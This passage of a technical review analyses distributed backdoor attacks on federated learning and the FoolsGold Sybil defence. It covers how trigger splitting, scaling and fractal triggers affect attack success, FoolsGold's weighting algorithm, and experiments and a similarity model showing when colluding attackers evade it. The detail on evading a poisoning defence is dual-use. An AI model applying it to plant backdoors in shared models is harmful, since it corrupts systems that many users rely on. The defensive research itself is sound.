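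The closest comparison is in an appendix on the single-shot attack, where the single attacker submits as many scaled updates as the distributed attackers. To keep the amount of trigger equal, the researchers cut the share of poisoned examples in each of the single attacker's batches to a quarter of the usual level (a third on the loan data). The distributed attack did better on the loan data and MNIST, and the single attacker did better on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet. The researchers attribute the single attacker's advantage on those two datasets to the scaling, which they think disturbs larger networks more. In another version, the single attacker kept its usual share of poisoned examples but used a quarter of its data each time, and the distributed backdoor lasted longer.

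Xie and colleagues call the first version not totally fair, because one client may attack four times while each distributed client attacks only once. That is a reasonable point about how many clients an attacker needs to control, but it isn't relevant to whether dividing the trigger helps. Their own fairest test of that question gave mixed results. In a controlled comparison, Lian and colleagues attributed most of the advantage to the extra attackers.

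### How Xie and colleagues explain the attack

Grad-CAM draws a heat map of the parts of an image that most affect a network's score for a given label. Xie and colleagues applied it to a handwritten 4 in a model poisoned by the repeated attack. With any one bar added, the model still classified the image as a 4 and the map did not highlight the corner. With all four bars, the model classified it as a 2 and the highlighted area moved to the corner. They show the same pattern for an 8 and a 5, and take the resemblance between the single-bar maps and the clean ones as evidence that the attack is stealthy.

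This is weak evidence for the larger claims. The maps cover only three digits from one dataset, and there are none of the single attacker's model for comparison. They also show how the model responds to images, whereas a defence on the server usually examines client updates, and an attack could be visible in one but not the other.

For the loan data, the researchers converted the poisoned network into a soft decision tree, a simpler model that makes it easier to see which features drive a decision. They scored each feature from 0 to about 100 by its rank in the tree. The six trigger features scored between 1 and 8 in the clean model and between 89 and 98 in the poisoned one, so the poisoned model had clearly learned to use them. But any successful backdoor on those features should raise their scores, including one from a single attacker. The scores therefore confirm that the attack worked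 but don't show why splitting the trigger would make it work better.

### What changes success at injection

Xie and colleagues also varied the trigger's properties one at a time in the single-shot setting, measuring the success rate as soon as the last piece was embedded. All but one of these experiments lack a single-attacker comparison, so they show when the distributed attack works but not when it beats a single attacker.

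On CIFAR-10, the attack's success rate passed 90% and hardly changed once the scaling factor exceeded 40, which corresponds to an effective scale of 0.4. Larger factors reduced clean accuracy more in larger networks. On Tiny-ImageNet, a factor of 110 cut clean accuracy to 2.75% in the round of the attack. Clean accuracy usually recovered within a few rounds, but a server that tested the model every round would notice the drop. This supports Chen and colleagues' objection that scaling is a poor choice for an attacker who cares about stealth.

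Xie and colleagues tested the effect of location by moving the trigger from the top left corner through the centre to the bottom right. On MNIST, the attack's success rate followed a U-shaped curve, lowest in the middle, where the digit is. They reason that the model needs those pixels for its ordinary task. Similarly, on the loan data, triggers on features that the clean model ignored succeeded more often than those on features it relied on.

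**Gap.** Moving the bars to the four corners of the image gave a low success rate on all three image datasets. Xie and colleagues suggest that convolutional networks, which process small neighbourhoods of pixels, cannot recognise the whole trigger when its pieces are so far apart. On MNIST, success also dropped at intermediate gaps, when the lower right bar landed on the digit. Lian and colleagues found that corner placement helped the split attack on CIFAR-10, with unscaled updates and random participation, so the poor corner result does not show a general limit of split triggers.

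Larger trigger pieces worked better up to a point, after which extra pixels added little. On MNIST, single-pixel pieces mostly failed. A single attacker using the corresponding four-pixel trigger also mostly failed, which suggests that the problem was the size of the whole trigger rather than its division among clients.

Attack success rose with the poison ratio, the share of poisoned images in each batch, and then fell. If a client poisons nearly everything, its model becomes bad at the ordinary task, and scaling its update makes the shared model bad at it too. When the malicious clients poisoned whole batches on MNIST, the shared model classified every image as a 2. Its attack success rate was 100% but its clean accuracy was about 10%, so the success rate is meaningless without the clean accuracy.

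**Interval.** The attack failed on all datasets when the malicious clients submitted their scaled updates in the same round. At an effective scale of 1 each, four updates add up to as much as four full replacements, and clean accuracy collapsed. The attackers in Bagdasaryan and colleagues' experiments avoided this by dividing the scaling among themselves. Very long intervals also failed, because the first pieces had faded from the model by the time the last arrived. On the loan data and MNIST, an intermediate interval worked best. On CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, any interval from 1 to 50 rounds gave about the same result.

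A real attacker does not choose the interval, although Xie and colleagues present that choice as an advantage over a single attacker. If four of 100 clients are malicious and the server draws ten at random per round, it takes about 20 rounds on average to draw each of the four at least once. The CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet results suggest that a backdoor could survive a wait that long, but the loan and MNIST results make this look less likely.

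### Later ways of dividing the work

Lian and colleagues coded nineteen studies of multi-client backdoors, with a cutoff in November 2026. Fourteen evaluate a trigger that clients divide among themselves. In the other five, the clients coordinate differently, for example by training on one shared trigger and adjusting their updates to look less suspicious.

**Overlapping pieces.** If only one client holds each piece, the attack loses a piece whenever the server doesn't select its holder. *Beyond Traditional Threats* (the 2024 paper already mentioned) instead gives each malicious client a different combination of the four pieces, leaving out only the empty set and the full trigger. Four clients hold one piece each, six hold two and four hold three, which makes $2^4 - 2 = 14$ clients. This is meant to teach the model how the pieces relate to one another as well as the pieces themselves. Lian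 and colleagues point out that the attack uses ten more malicious clients than Xie and colleagues did, which makes a comparison between the two uneven.

Lian and colleagues describe a more efficient form of overlap in SSRDBA, a 2025 attack that borrows the idea of secret sharing from cryptography. The trigger pieces form a cycle, and each client holds several consecutive ones. With four pieces and two per client, any three of the four clients cover the whole trigger. They also describe SATA, another 2025 attack, in which each client sometimes trains on other clients' pieces together with its own.

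Some models classify graphs, such as molecules with atoms as nodes and chemical bonds as edges. Unlike an image, a graph has no fixed positions in which to place a pattern. In *More is Better (Mostly)*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2022) had each malicious client insert its own small random graph into its training examples. They generated these pieces first and then joined them into the whole trigger, because splitting an existing graph is computationally hard. In their main experiments, two or three of five clients were malicious and poisoned every round. In almost all cases, this distributed attack did better than one client with the whole trigger, or about equally well.

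In most cases, single pieces worked about as well as the whole trigger, unlike in Xie and colleagues' image experiments, even when one client had trained on the whole trigger and no client had trained on a piece. The gap between the whole trigger and its pieces is therefore not inherent to distributed backdoors. Xu and colleagues also gave all the malicious clients the same piece, which did not make the attack stronger. In *Distributed Backdoor Attacks on Federated Graph Learning and Certified Defenses* (2024), the malicious clients find the most important nodes and edges in each graph and put their pieces there instead of placing them at random. The attacker combines all the pieces at test time.

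*Time Bandits*, a 2024 attack included in a survey by Lian and colleagues, targets models that process streams of events over time. Each malicious device puts its trigger in a different time slice of the recording. If the server selects the attackers only early in training, the model can lose the backdoor.

**Fractal patterns.** A piece of a trigger gives a weaker signal than the whole, so distributed attackers may need more poisoned data. Wang, Shen and Lam (2025), in *Unveiling Hidden Threats*, tried to avoid this with the Koch curve, a fractal in which each part looks like a smaller copy of the whole. On CIFAR-10, with 10 malicious clients among 100, their attack reached a 92.3% success rate with 1,120 poisoned images, and DBA reached 78.5% with 1,795. (Elsewhere the paper gives 1,250 images for the same 92.3%.)

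The theory behind the attack is much weaker than these numbers. The paper's theorems limit each of 16 fractal pieces to at most a sixteenth of the whole trigger's strength but allow ordinary pieces up to about a ninth, so they do not show that fractal pieces are stronger. The algorithm also has each client assemble all the shrunken copies of the curve with slightly altered angles. Because the curve is self-similar, this produces a distorted version of the whole trigger, so the improvement over DBA may come partly from undoing the split. The experiments cannot settle this because all three rival attacks were distributed and none used a plain whole trigger.

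In *Structure-Aware Distributed Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2026), a follow-up from the same group, Wang, Shen and colleagues argue that the network matters as much as the trigger pattern. They divide the strength of a network's response to a fractal pattern by the strength of its response to a conventional trigger, and report that this ratio correlates strongly with attack success. Networks that carry signals forward along several paths, such as ResNet and DenseNet, kept the backdoor best. Lian and colleagues do not classify this as an established split-trigger attack, but they do classify the group's next attack as one. That attack, also from 2026, combines fine-grained triggers with aligned client updates.

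Some federated systems are decentralised. They have no server, and each client averages its model with those of its neighbours. Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) found in *DBA-DFL* that the success of the distributed attack in these systems depends on where the malicious clients are in the network. A malicious update weakens as it passes through honest clients, so attackers who are close together reach only part of the network. With 10 attackers among 40 clients, the ordinary distributed attack did worse than the attack that used the whole trigger, whereas Xie and colleagues had found the opposite.

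Their remedy groups nearby attackers into clusters and gives each cluster a complete set of trigger pieces, which its members exchange at random in every round. Because the attackers do not know the network's layout, each one trains the model on a unique mislabelled image, and the others estimate their distance from that attacker by how weakly their own models learn it. The clustered attack beat both alternatives on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Liu and colleagues equalised the number of trigger pixels across the attacks but, as Lian and colleagues note, did not vary the number of attackers and the division of the trigger separately.

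## How FoolsGold detects Sybils and what its authors tested

FoolsGold detects Sybils by comparing clients' updates with one another. Fung and colleagues assume that Sybils' updates point in more similar directions than honest clients' updates, because Sybils share one malicious aim, such as making the model classify 1s as 7s, while honest clients hold different data. The server can therefore reduce the influence of clients whose updates are too alike. It doesn't need to know how many attackers there are or hold its own test data, and clients train as before.

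Most earlier defences instead trust updates that lie close together and distrust outliers, which makes sense if most clients are honest. But an adversary who can create identities at will can make its own updates the ones that lie close together.

Similarity between Sybils can be hard to detect in a single round because each training step uses a random batch of examples. Even two Sybils with identical data send different updates, and the smaller the batch, the more the updates differ. An attacker can also ignore the batch size the server asks for. Fung and colleagues therefore designed FoolsGold to compare the updates clients have sent over the whole of training.

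### From client updates to weights

For each client $i$, the server adds up all the updates it has received so far:

$$H_i = \sum_{s \le t} \Delta_{i,s}$$

Random differences between batches tend to cancel in this sum, while a constant aim accumulates. The server then computes the cosine similarity of every pair of histories,

$$c_{ij} = \frac{H_i \cdot H_j}{\|H_i\|\,\|H_j\|}$$

Fung and colleagues prefer cosine similarity to distance because a Sybil can change the length of its update without undermining its attack, but changing the direction moves the update away from the attacker's goal. The length of an honest update also depends on settings such as the client's learning rate, which the server may not control.

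FoolsGold compares only indicative features, the parameters that matter most to the model's predictions. It looks for them in the output layer, the last layer of the network, which gives each class a score. A large parameter there strongly affects some class's score. The server can ignore the small parameters or weight each parameter by its size. Without this filter, Sybils could disguise themselves by differing in parameters that don't affect predictions, such as those attached to the black border of a digit image. Fung and colleagues leave out the hidden layers, whose parameters do not map directly onto predictions.

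Next, the server finds each client's highest similarity to any other client, $v_i = \max_{j \neq i} c_{ij}$. One close match is enough to make a client suspicious, so adding more Sybils doesn't help an adversary.

An honest client may also resemble the Sybils. If the Sybils label 1s as 7s, for example, a client with genuine 7s also pushes the model towards answering "7". FoolsGold handles this with a step called pardoning. Whenever $v_j > v_i$, it replaces $c_{ij}$ with

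$$c_{ij} \cdot \frac{v_i}{v_j}$$

Sybils usually have a closer match than the honest client does, so this reduces the honest client's similarity to them but barely changes the Sybils' similarity to one another.

The server turns the remaining similarities into a score and divides by the highest score among all clients:

$$\alpha_i = 1 - \max_{j \neq i} c_{ij}, \qquad \alpha_i \leftarrow \frac{\alpha_i}{\max_k \alpha_k}$$

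The least suspicious client therefore always scores 1. Fung and colleagues justify this by assuming that at least one client is honest, and they also want FoolsGold to penalise nobody when all clients are honest.

Finally, the logit function pushes the scores towards the extremes:

$$\alpha_i \leftarrow \kappa\left(\ln\frac{\alpha_i}{1-\alpha_i} + 0.5\right)$$

The server sets negative results to 0 and results above 1 to 1. The confidence parameter $\kappa$ was 1 in the experiments. At that value, the result is 0 when $\ln\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} = -0.5$ and 1 when it equals $+0.5$, so

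$$\alpha = \frac{e^{-0.5}}{1+e^{-0.5}} \approx 0.38 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \alpha = \frac{e^{0.5}}{1+e^{0.5}} \approx 0.62$$

A client with a rescaled score below about 0.38 has no influence on the model, and one above about 0.62 has full influence. (The paper's appendix has formulas for these cut-offs with other values of $\kappa$, but they match the algorithm only at $\kappa = 1$. At $\kappa = 2$, the algorithm gives 0.38 and 0.50, while the appendix gives 0.27 and 0.73.)

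The new shared model is $G_{t+1} = G_t + \sum_i \alpha_i \Delta_i$. This is a weighted sum, not an average, so the step grows with the number of clients. *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (Werthenbach and Pouwelse, 2023), a master's thesis at Delft, describes a version that normalises the weights and averages the models. Anyone comparing results from different implementations should check which rule each implementation uses.

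### A worked example

Take two Sybils and two honest clients. The Sybils' similarity to each other is 0.95, and every other pair has a similarity of 0.1.

Each Sybil's highest similarity to another client is 0.95, and each honest client's is 0.1. Pardoning reduces an honest client's similarity to a Sybil from 0.1 to $0.1 \times 0.1/0.95 \approx 0.01$, but its similarity to the other honest client stays at 0.1. Each honest client therefore scores 0.9, and each Sybil scores 0.05. Dividing by 0.9 gives 1 for the honest clients and about 0.056 for the Sybils. The logit of 0.056 is about −2.8, and the result is still negative after adding 0.5, so the Sybils' weight is 0.

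If the Sybils are less alike, only their own score changes:

| Similarity between the Sybils | Score | Rescaled score | Sybils' final weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.056 | 0 |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 1 |

At a similarity of 0.3, the Sybils are three times as similar to each other as any other pair of clients, but they keep their full weight. In this example, FoolsGold starts reducing their weight at about 0.44 and removes them completely at about 0.66. These thresholds depend on how similar the honest clients are, because the rescaling step divides by the best honest score.

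The example also shows why the logit step is necessary. Without it, each Sybil would keep a weight of 0.056. Two Sybils with that weight would be harmless, but 990 would have a combined weight of 55, compared with 10 for ten honest clients.

Suppose one honest client has a similarity of 0.6 to the Sybils because it holds data from the class they are targeting. Without pardoning, its weight would be 0.28. Pardoning lowers the similarity to $0.6 \times 0.6/0.95 \approx 0.38$, so the client keeps its full weight.

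### What Fung and colleagues tested

The experiments cover four classification tasks. In the basic set-up, each honest client holds all the data for one class, so there are as many honest clients as classes. The clients' datasets are therefore about as different as they can be, which suits FoolsGold.

| Dataset | Task | Honest clients | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 10 | One layer |
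| VGGFace2 | Recognising 10 people's faces | 10 | SqueezeNet or VGGNet11, both pretrained |
| KDDCup | Types of network traffic | 23 | One layer |
| Amazon | Product reviews in 50 classes | 50 | One layer |

In three of the four tasks, the output layer is the whole model. Only the face experiments test FoolsGold on a deep network, where the output layer is a small part of the model, and they include just the ten people with the most photographs.

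They also turned off the update history and the filter for indicative features by default, so most of the results come from a simpler defence that compares only the current round's updates. (For the face models, it still compared only the output layer.) The results are evidence that similarity within a round can be enough to detect Sybils that do nothing to hide it, but only limited evidence about the full algorithm.

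Without a defence, two Sybils with mislabelled 1s achieved a 96.2% attack success rate on MNIST. FoolsGold stopped most versions of this attack with little loss of accuracy. In the most extreme test, it blocked the attack even with 990 Sybils and ten honest clients. If anything, more Sybils make detection easier, because there are more similar pairs to find. Fung and colleagues also tested five Sybils on MNIST with every combination of a true digit and a false label, and the success rate never exceeded 2%.

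The researchers compared FoolsGold with Multi-Krum, which measures how far each update is from its nearest neighbours, discards the most distant ones and averages the rest. The server must choose in advance how many to discard, so the researchers gave Multi-Krum the exact number of Sybils, which no real server would know. Multi-Krum worked until a third of the clients were Sybils and failed beyond that, while FoolsGold still worked with nine Sybils against ten honest clients. Multi-Krum did badly because each honest client held examples of a different digit. This made the honest updates far apart, while the Sybils' were close together, so Multi-Krum discarded honest updates.

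In *The Limitations of Federated Learning in Sybil Settings*, a revised version of the work, Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2020) repeated the comparison with two more defences, the median of each parameter across clients and the trimmed mean. Both failed as the number of Sybils grew. As before, only one honest client held the class under attack, which makes the test hard for all of these defences.

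The backdoor test used one white pixel in the bottom right corner of an MNIST image as the trigger and 7 as the target label. Each Sybil held a different random set of digits, all with that pixel added. FoolsGold blocked the backdoor with up to nine Sybils. The backdoor also failed with only one attacker, but Fung and colleagues report that the model's test accuracy fell below 80% because it recognised few genuine 7s. The attacker and the honest client holding the 7s were both pushing the model towards that label, and FoolsGold wrongly penalised the honest client. It also wrongly penalised an honest client in the KDDCup test with one attacker.

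The attack did no better when the Sybils mixed correctly labelled examples into their data. With 20% to 80% of the examples poisoned, it succeeded at most 0.3% of the time. FoolsGold also worked with different batch sizes, except for batches of one example on the Amazon reviews, where the attack succeeded 4.76% of the time. The Amazon model has 10,000 input features and very little data, so similarities between updates are noisy.

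To check that each step was needed, they removed the history, pardoning and the logit one at a time:

- Without the history, five Sybils with a batch size of one and 80% poisoned data got through on MNIST.
- Without pardoning, the attack on KDDCup still failed, but the model made more errors on ordinary data, especially on the targeted class.
- Without the logit, the 990 Sybils succeeded.

The first result makes the default setting hard to justify, because it shows that the history matters in the noisy conditions where Sybils are hardest to spot.

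Fung and colleagues also prove that training converges as if the Sybils were absent, but the proof assumes that FoolsGold gives every Sybil a weight of 0 and every honest client a weight of 1. FoolsGold assigns these weights if the Sybils' histories become similar enough and the honest clients' histories remain different enough, which is an empirical question.

### Assumptions and limits

FoolsGold cannot distinguish a single malicious client from an honest client with unusual data, because there is no other attacker whose updates resemble its own. Fung and colleagues suggest combining FoolsGold with a defence designed for small numbers of attackers. When five Sybils and one separate attacker acted at the same time on MNIST, FoolsGold alone missed the separate attacker and Multi-Krum alone failed against the Sybils. Using both, with Multi-Krum set to discard one update, stopped both attacks.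 The 2020 paper describes the lone attack as single-shot model replacement.

Fung and colleagues exclude attacks that scale up malicious updates, arguing that other methods can detect unusually long ones. This is reasonable for one part of a larger defence, but FoolsGold ignores an update's length, so it needs a separate length check.

The server must also see each client's update, which rules out ordinary secure aggregation, and clients must train in synchronous rounds. Every class needs at least one honest client with correctly labelled examples. Otherwise the model cannot learn to classify that class correctly under any aggregation rule.

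To use the history, the server has to recognise each client from one round to the next and store a vector for each, which would be difficult with millions of phones. A Sybil that leaves and rejoins under a new name loses its history. All clients in the basic MNIST experiment took part in every iteration, so the results do not show how well the history works when a server samples each client only occasionally.

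Computing the similarities took less than 1.5 seconds with 50 clients. But the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of clients, from 1,225 for 50 clients to 499,500 for 1,000. Werthenbach and Pouwelse measured this quadratic growth on a small image network and ran out of memory.

**Informed Sybils.** Sybils that know about FoolsGold can make their updates less alike, but then only part of each Sybil's influence serves the attack. Fung and colleagues found that the filter for indicative features could stop one version of this strategy, but that a patient, well-coordinated adversary could still succeed with many more identities than it would need against an undefended system. The adversary can't easily work out how many it needs, because that depends on the honest clients' data. Where identities are easy to create, however, needing more of them may not deter an attacker much.

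Fung and colleagues make narrower claims in the 2020 paper than in the 2018 version. They classify Sybils by their data, their coordination and whether they stay in the system. "Clones" train on identical data, "act-alikes" train on different data, and "clowns" send artificial updates that don't come from any dataset. Fung and colleagues describe FoolsGold as a defence against targeted poisoning by clones that remain in the system. They also introduce training inflation, in which Sybils keep the model from meeting its stopping condition to waste everyone's time and computing power, but they do not present FoolsGold as a remedy for it.

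The paper's Sybil categories don't quite match its experiments. In the single-pixel backdoor test, the Sybils held different images, so they were act-alikes by the paper's definition. FoolsGold still detected them, probably because they shared a trigger and a target label. The paper's conclusion lists distributed backdoors, whose attackers share only the label, among the strategies FoolsGold does not defend against well.

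### Later tests on plain Sybil poisoning

Werthenbach and Pouwelse independently confirmed that FoolsGold works against Sybils that make no effort to differ from one another, reproducing its advantage over federated averaging on CIFAR-10 with a small convolutional network. However, they found it unreliable in decentralised learning, where each participant sees only its neighbours' models and the defence's performance depended heavily on the layout of the network. A participant connected to only one Sybil has no second Sybil to compare it with, so it faces the lone-attacker problem even when the network contains many Sybils.

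Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues (2022) report the least favourable results for FoolsGold in *Defending against the Label-flipping Attack in Federated Learning*. They had attackers relabel 7s as 1s on MNIST, with up to half of the 100 clients malicious. When the clients' data were IID, so that each had a similar mix of digits, FoolsGold did worse than every other method. The attack succeeded against it almost every time, although even plain averaging did well. Honest clients' output-layer updates were so alike that FoolsGold penalised them and let some of the attackers through.

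The algorithm's rescaling step helps explain this. If the honest clients in the worked example have a similarity of 0.9 instead of 0.1, they score 0.1 and the Sybils score 0.05. Rescaling turns these scores into 1 and 0.5, so the Sybils get half of full weight instead of none.

These results seem to contradict the original experiments, in which Fung and colleagues gave ten honest clients IID data and still kept the attack's success rate to about 1% or less. The results probably differ because the clients did different amounts of training between updates. In most of Fung and colleagues' tests, each client took a single step on a small batch, and they say this randomness made honest clients' updates differ from one another. Jebreel and colleagues had each client make three passes over its data, which averages out much of the randomness and leaves honest updates more similar. Since real systems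 use several local passes to reduce communication, the later test is closer to practice in this respect.

They also divided MNIST so that each client held one digit, as in the original experiments, but with ten clients for every digit. FoolsGold did poorly again because honest clients with the same digit resembled one another as much as colluding Sybils would, so the defence penalised them. The original experiments avoided this problem because each honest client had a different digit.

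The results on other datasets were better, but mixed. FoolsGold was effective on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients and IID data, because the photographs vary enough to make honest updates differ. On a set of film reviews with only two classes, it performed almost as well as the defence Jebreel and colleagues proposed, and better than the rest. But it became much less effective on CIFAR-10 when the data was moderately non-IID. In that test, the attackers' datasets differed too, so the small part of their updates that came from relabelled dogs no longer made them stand out. FoolsGold therefore needs the Sybils to be clearly more alike than the honest clients are, which diversity among honest clients does not guarantee.

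Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK: Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, classify FoolsGold as a defence for non-IID data and say that early defences of this type often generalise poorly. Their summary table wrongly lists an honest majority as a requirement of FoolsGold. The algorithm has no such condition, and the test with 990 Sybils contradicts the claim.

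Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar (2026), in *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records*, tested FoolsGold on a model that predicted whether a patient would die in hospital. They used 546,028 admissions, divided unevenly among ten simulated hospitals. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died above one who survived, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Without an attack, the model trained with FoolsGold reached an AUC of 0.889.

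From round 10, up to 15 Sybils, all sending the same random update, joined the ten hospitals. FoolsGold kept the AUC at 0.888 even when Sybils made up 60% of participants. It was the only defence based on the content of updates that withstood this attack at every number of Sybils tested. It also withstood Sybils that trained on real patient records with reversed labels. When these Sybils made up half of the participants, the AUC was 0.892 with FoolsGold, but between 0.11 and 0.25 with the median, the trimmed mean, Krum (the version of Multi-Krum that keeps a single update) and norm clipping.

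When the Sybils varied their updates enough, they became less alike than the hospitals, whose updates all reflected similar clinical patterns, so FoolsGold reduced the hospitals' weight instead. With only five Sybils, a third of the participants, the Sybils' share of the total weight rose from about a third at round 10 to all of it by round 26. The AUC fell to 0.464.

These Sybils sabotaged the model with random updates, which is easier than planting a backdoor while preserving clean accuracy. Krum still worked against five or ten of them. However, the test shows that the similarity rule can exclude honest clients, which is worse than only missing the attackers.

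Tertulino and colleagues propose to check identities instead, with an authority that issues a digital credential to each hospital. Their system rejected every Sybil in the tests, but it relies on a trustworthy issuer and a known set of members. Fung and colleagues, by contrast, assumed that an adversary could get past account checks. The credential system also did not stop a hospital with a valid credential from poisoning its own updates. In one of three runs, a single hospital with reversed labels reduced the AUC to 0.480, and adding the median as a second defence prevented this.

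## Tests of distributed backdoors against FoolsGold

Xie and colleagues, who introduced the distributed backdoor attack, also tested it against FoolsGold and concluded that it evades the defence. Their measurements support the narrower claim that FoolsGold did not stop the attack, though it removed a good part of the attackers' weight on three of the four datasets. Their comparison with a single attacker also had the same flaw as their undefended experiments, because the distributed attack used three or four malicious clients against one.

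### The test in the DBA paper

Xie and colleagues ran only the repeated attack against FoolsGold because they considered the scaled updates of the single-shot version easier to detect. The colluding clients were made to participate in every round, so the server could always compare them with one another, which is the most favourable case for FoolsGold. In the baseline, one attacker with the whole trigger took part in every round alongside nine honest clients.

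On the three image datasets, the distributed attack's success rate was clearly higher than the single attacker's and rose faster. On MNIST, it reached 91.55% in round 30, when the single attacker's was 2.91%. The attack on MNIST began at round 10, so by round 30 the server had received about 80 malicious updates from the distributed attackers and about 20 from the single one.

Xie and colleagues also report the average weight that FoolsGold gave each attacker:

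| Dataset | Weight of each distributed attacker | Sum | Single attacker | Distributed attackers' share of total weight | Single attacker's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.00, 1.00, 0.99, 0.99 | 3.98 | 1.00 | 40% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.87, 0.26, 0.37, 0.32 | 1.82 | 0.79 | 23% | 8% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.88, 0.87, 0.34, 0.26 | 2.35 | 0.99 | 28% | 10% |
| Loan records | 0.31, 0.31, 0.57 | 1.18 | 0.98 | 14% | 10% |

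The two columns of shares are rough conversions that do not appear in the paper. They assume that honest clients kept full weight, because Xie and colleagues report only the attackers' weights. If FoolsGold also penalised honest clients, the attackers' actual shares were larger.

### Did the attack evade detection?

On MNIST, all four attackers kept practically full weight, so FoolsGold had no more effect on them than plain averaging. Their updates may have differed from one another. Alternatively, the honest clients may have resembled one another as much as the attackers did, since the rescaling step gives every client full weight when all are equally alike. Jebreel and colleagues later found that honest MNIST updates can be very similar. The attackers' weights alone are not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

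On CIFAR-10, FoolsGold cut the weights of three of the four attackers to between 0.26 and 0.37, leaving the four with less than half of their possible combined weight of 4. Xie and colleagues attribute this to the attackers' shared target label. The attackers were not well hidden, but their combined weight was still 2.3 times that of the single attacker. On Tiny-ImageNet, FoolsGold similarly cut two attackers' weights heavily and left the other two almost unchanged.

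The results on the loan data are harder to interpret. Xie and colleagues write that FoolsGold could not tell malicious updates from clean ones there and gave the attackers high weights. That fits the single attacker's weight of 0.98, but the three distributed attackers averaged only 0.39 each, the lowest figure on any dataset. Their weights also varied widely, with a reported sum of 1.18 and a spread of 1.15, presumably a standard deviation. The spread of the sum would have been about 0.70 if the three weights had varied independently, and 1.21 if they had moved in perfect step. So FoolsGold probably blocked all three attackers at some times and admitted all three at others. A repeated attack can make progress whenever its updates get through.

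The single attacker kept a weight of at least 0.98 on three datasets and 0.79 on CIFAR-10, so FoolsGold did not cause its failure. On MNIST, it had full weight but reached an attack success rate of only 2.91%, because one unscaled client in ten had made little progress after 20 rounds. The gap between the distributed attack's 91.55% and the single attacker's 2.91% mostly reflects having four attackers at full weight instead of one. Xie and colleagues nearly concede this by attributing the result to the larger sum of the distributed attackers' weights.

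Fung and colleagues designed FoolsGold so that an adversary gains nothing by adding identities, but on every dataset the group of attackers had more combined weight than the lone attacker. The models in these experiments ended up backdoored even where FoolsGold had correctly reduced most of the attackers' weights.

FoolsGold penalised the CIFAR-10 attackers, who poisoned 5 of every 64 images, but not the MNIST attackers, who poisoned 20 of every 64. The share of poisoned images does not explain this difference, since one would expect a larger share to make attackers look more alike. The network and the similarity of the honest clients probably mattered at least as much as the poison.

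### The missing comparison

A test of whether splitting the trigger helps against FoolsGold would run the same four attackers twice under the defence, once with a piece of the trigger each and once with the whole trigger each. If the whole-trigger attackers lost nearly all their weight on CIFAR-10 while the split-trigger attackers kept 1.82, splitting would help attackers evade the defence. If both groups kept about the same weight, the number of attackers would explain the result.

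Lian and colleagues found no such comparison, under any defence, in the nineteen attack studies they coded. They judge the claim that splitting evades defences to be confounded with the attackers' resources. Their own experiments include both groups of attackers, but they tested Multi-Krum, FLAME, FLTrust and clipping with noise, not FoolsGold. They report that splitting did not help updates get past these defences, but none of the four penalises clients whose updates are too similar, so the result may not carry over to FoolsGold.

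In 2018, Fung and colleagues tested FoolsGold against Sybils that all trained on the same one-pixel trigger, and it blocked the backdoor with up to nine of them. Comparing this result with the 91.55% that Xie and colleagues report on MNIST can't show whether splitting the trigger made the difference, because the experiments also differed in other ways, any of which could affect how similar the updates are. Fung and colleagues used a one-layer model and ten honest clients with one digit each, and their Sybils added the trigger to every image. Xie and colleagues used a convolutional network, spread the digits unevenly over 100 clients and poisoned less than a third of each batch.

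The benchmark FLPoison, by Zhang and colleagues, comes closest to the missing test. It combines 15 attacks with 17 defences on two datasets, under two training algorithms and two degrees of data heterogeneity, for 2,040 settings. The defences include FoolsGold, and the attacks include both the distributed attack and BadNets, in which every malicious client trains on the same whole trigger. But the benchmark's version of the distributed attack also scales up the malicious updates, as the single-shot attack does, whereas BadNets only poisons data. A difference between their results could therefore come from the scaling. The code is public, so an unscaled version would be fairly easy to test.

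### How splitting changes similarity

A simple model shows when splitting could matter. Suppose a malicious update has three parts at right angles to one another: a push towards the target label, of length $a$, which all the attackers share; a response to the trigger, of length $b$; and an effect of the client's own ordinary data, of length $d$, which differs from client to client. If two attackers hold separate trigger pieces, only the first part is common to both. If both use the whole trigger, the first two parts are. Their cosine similarities are

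$$c_{\text{split}} = \frac{a^2}{a^2+b^2+d^2}, \qquad c_{\text{whole}} = \frac{a^2+b^2}{a^2+b^2+d^2}$$

Attackers with overlapping pieces fall in between. If the trigger has four pieces and each client holds two neighbouring ones, adjacent clients share half of the trigger response, so $b^2/2$ replaces $b^2$ in the numerator of the second formula. The table below applies FoolsGold's rule to each case, with honest clients that have a similarity of 0.1 to everyone else, as in the earlier worked example:

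| Lengths of the three parts | Separate pieces | Overlapping pieces | Whole trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | Similarity 0.33, weight 1 | Similarity 0.50, weight 0.72 | Similarity 0.67, weight 0 |
| Own data twice as long | Similarity 0.17, weight 1 | Similarity 0.25, weight 1 | Similarity 0.33, weight 1 |
| Shared push twice as long | Similarity 0.67, weight 0 | Similarity 0.75, weight 0 | Similarity 0.83, weight 0 |

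Splitting the trigger changes whether FoolsGold catches the attackers only in the first row. When the clients' own data dominate the updates, FoolsGold misses the attackers even when they all use the whole trigger. When the push towards the target label dominates, it catches them however they divide the trigger. The numbers are illustrative, and real updates are unlikely to separate so neatly, but the example shows why the experiment is necessary. It also suggests that overlapping trigger pieces, which protect an attack against absent clients, make the attackers easier to detect.

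There is a reason to expect the shared push to be large in the output layer, which is the only layer FoolsGold compares. For one training image, the gradient of the usual classification loss with respect to the output weights of class $k$ is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W_k} = (q_k - y_k)\,h$$

where $q_k$ is the probability the model gives to class $k$, $y_k$ is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others, and $h$ is the output of the previous layer. When an attacker relabels a 7 as a 2, training moves the weights for "2" towards $h$ and the weights for "7" away from it. Until the network has learned to respond to the trigger, $h$ mostly reflects the handwritten 7, whichever bar the attacker added. Attackers with different bars therefore change the same output weights in similar directions. This agrees with Xie and colleagues' explanation that the common target label gave the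 attackers away on CIFAR-10.

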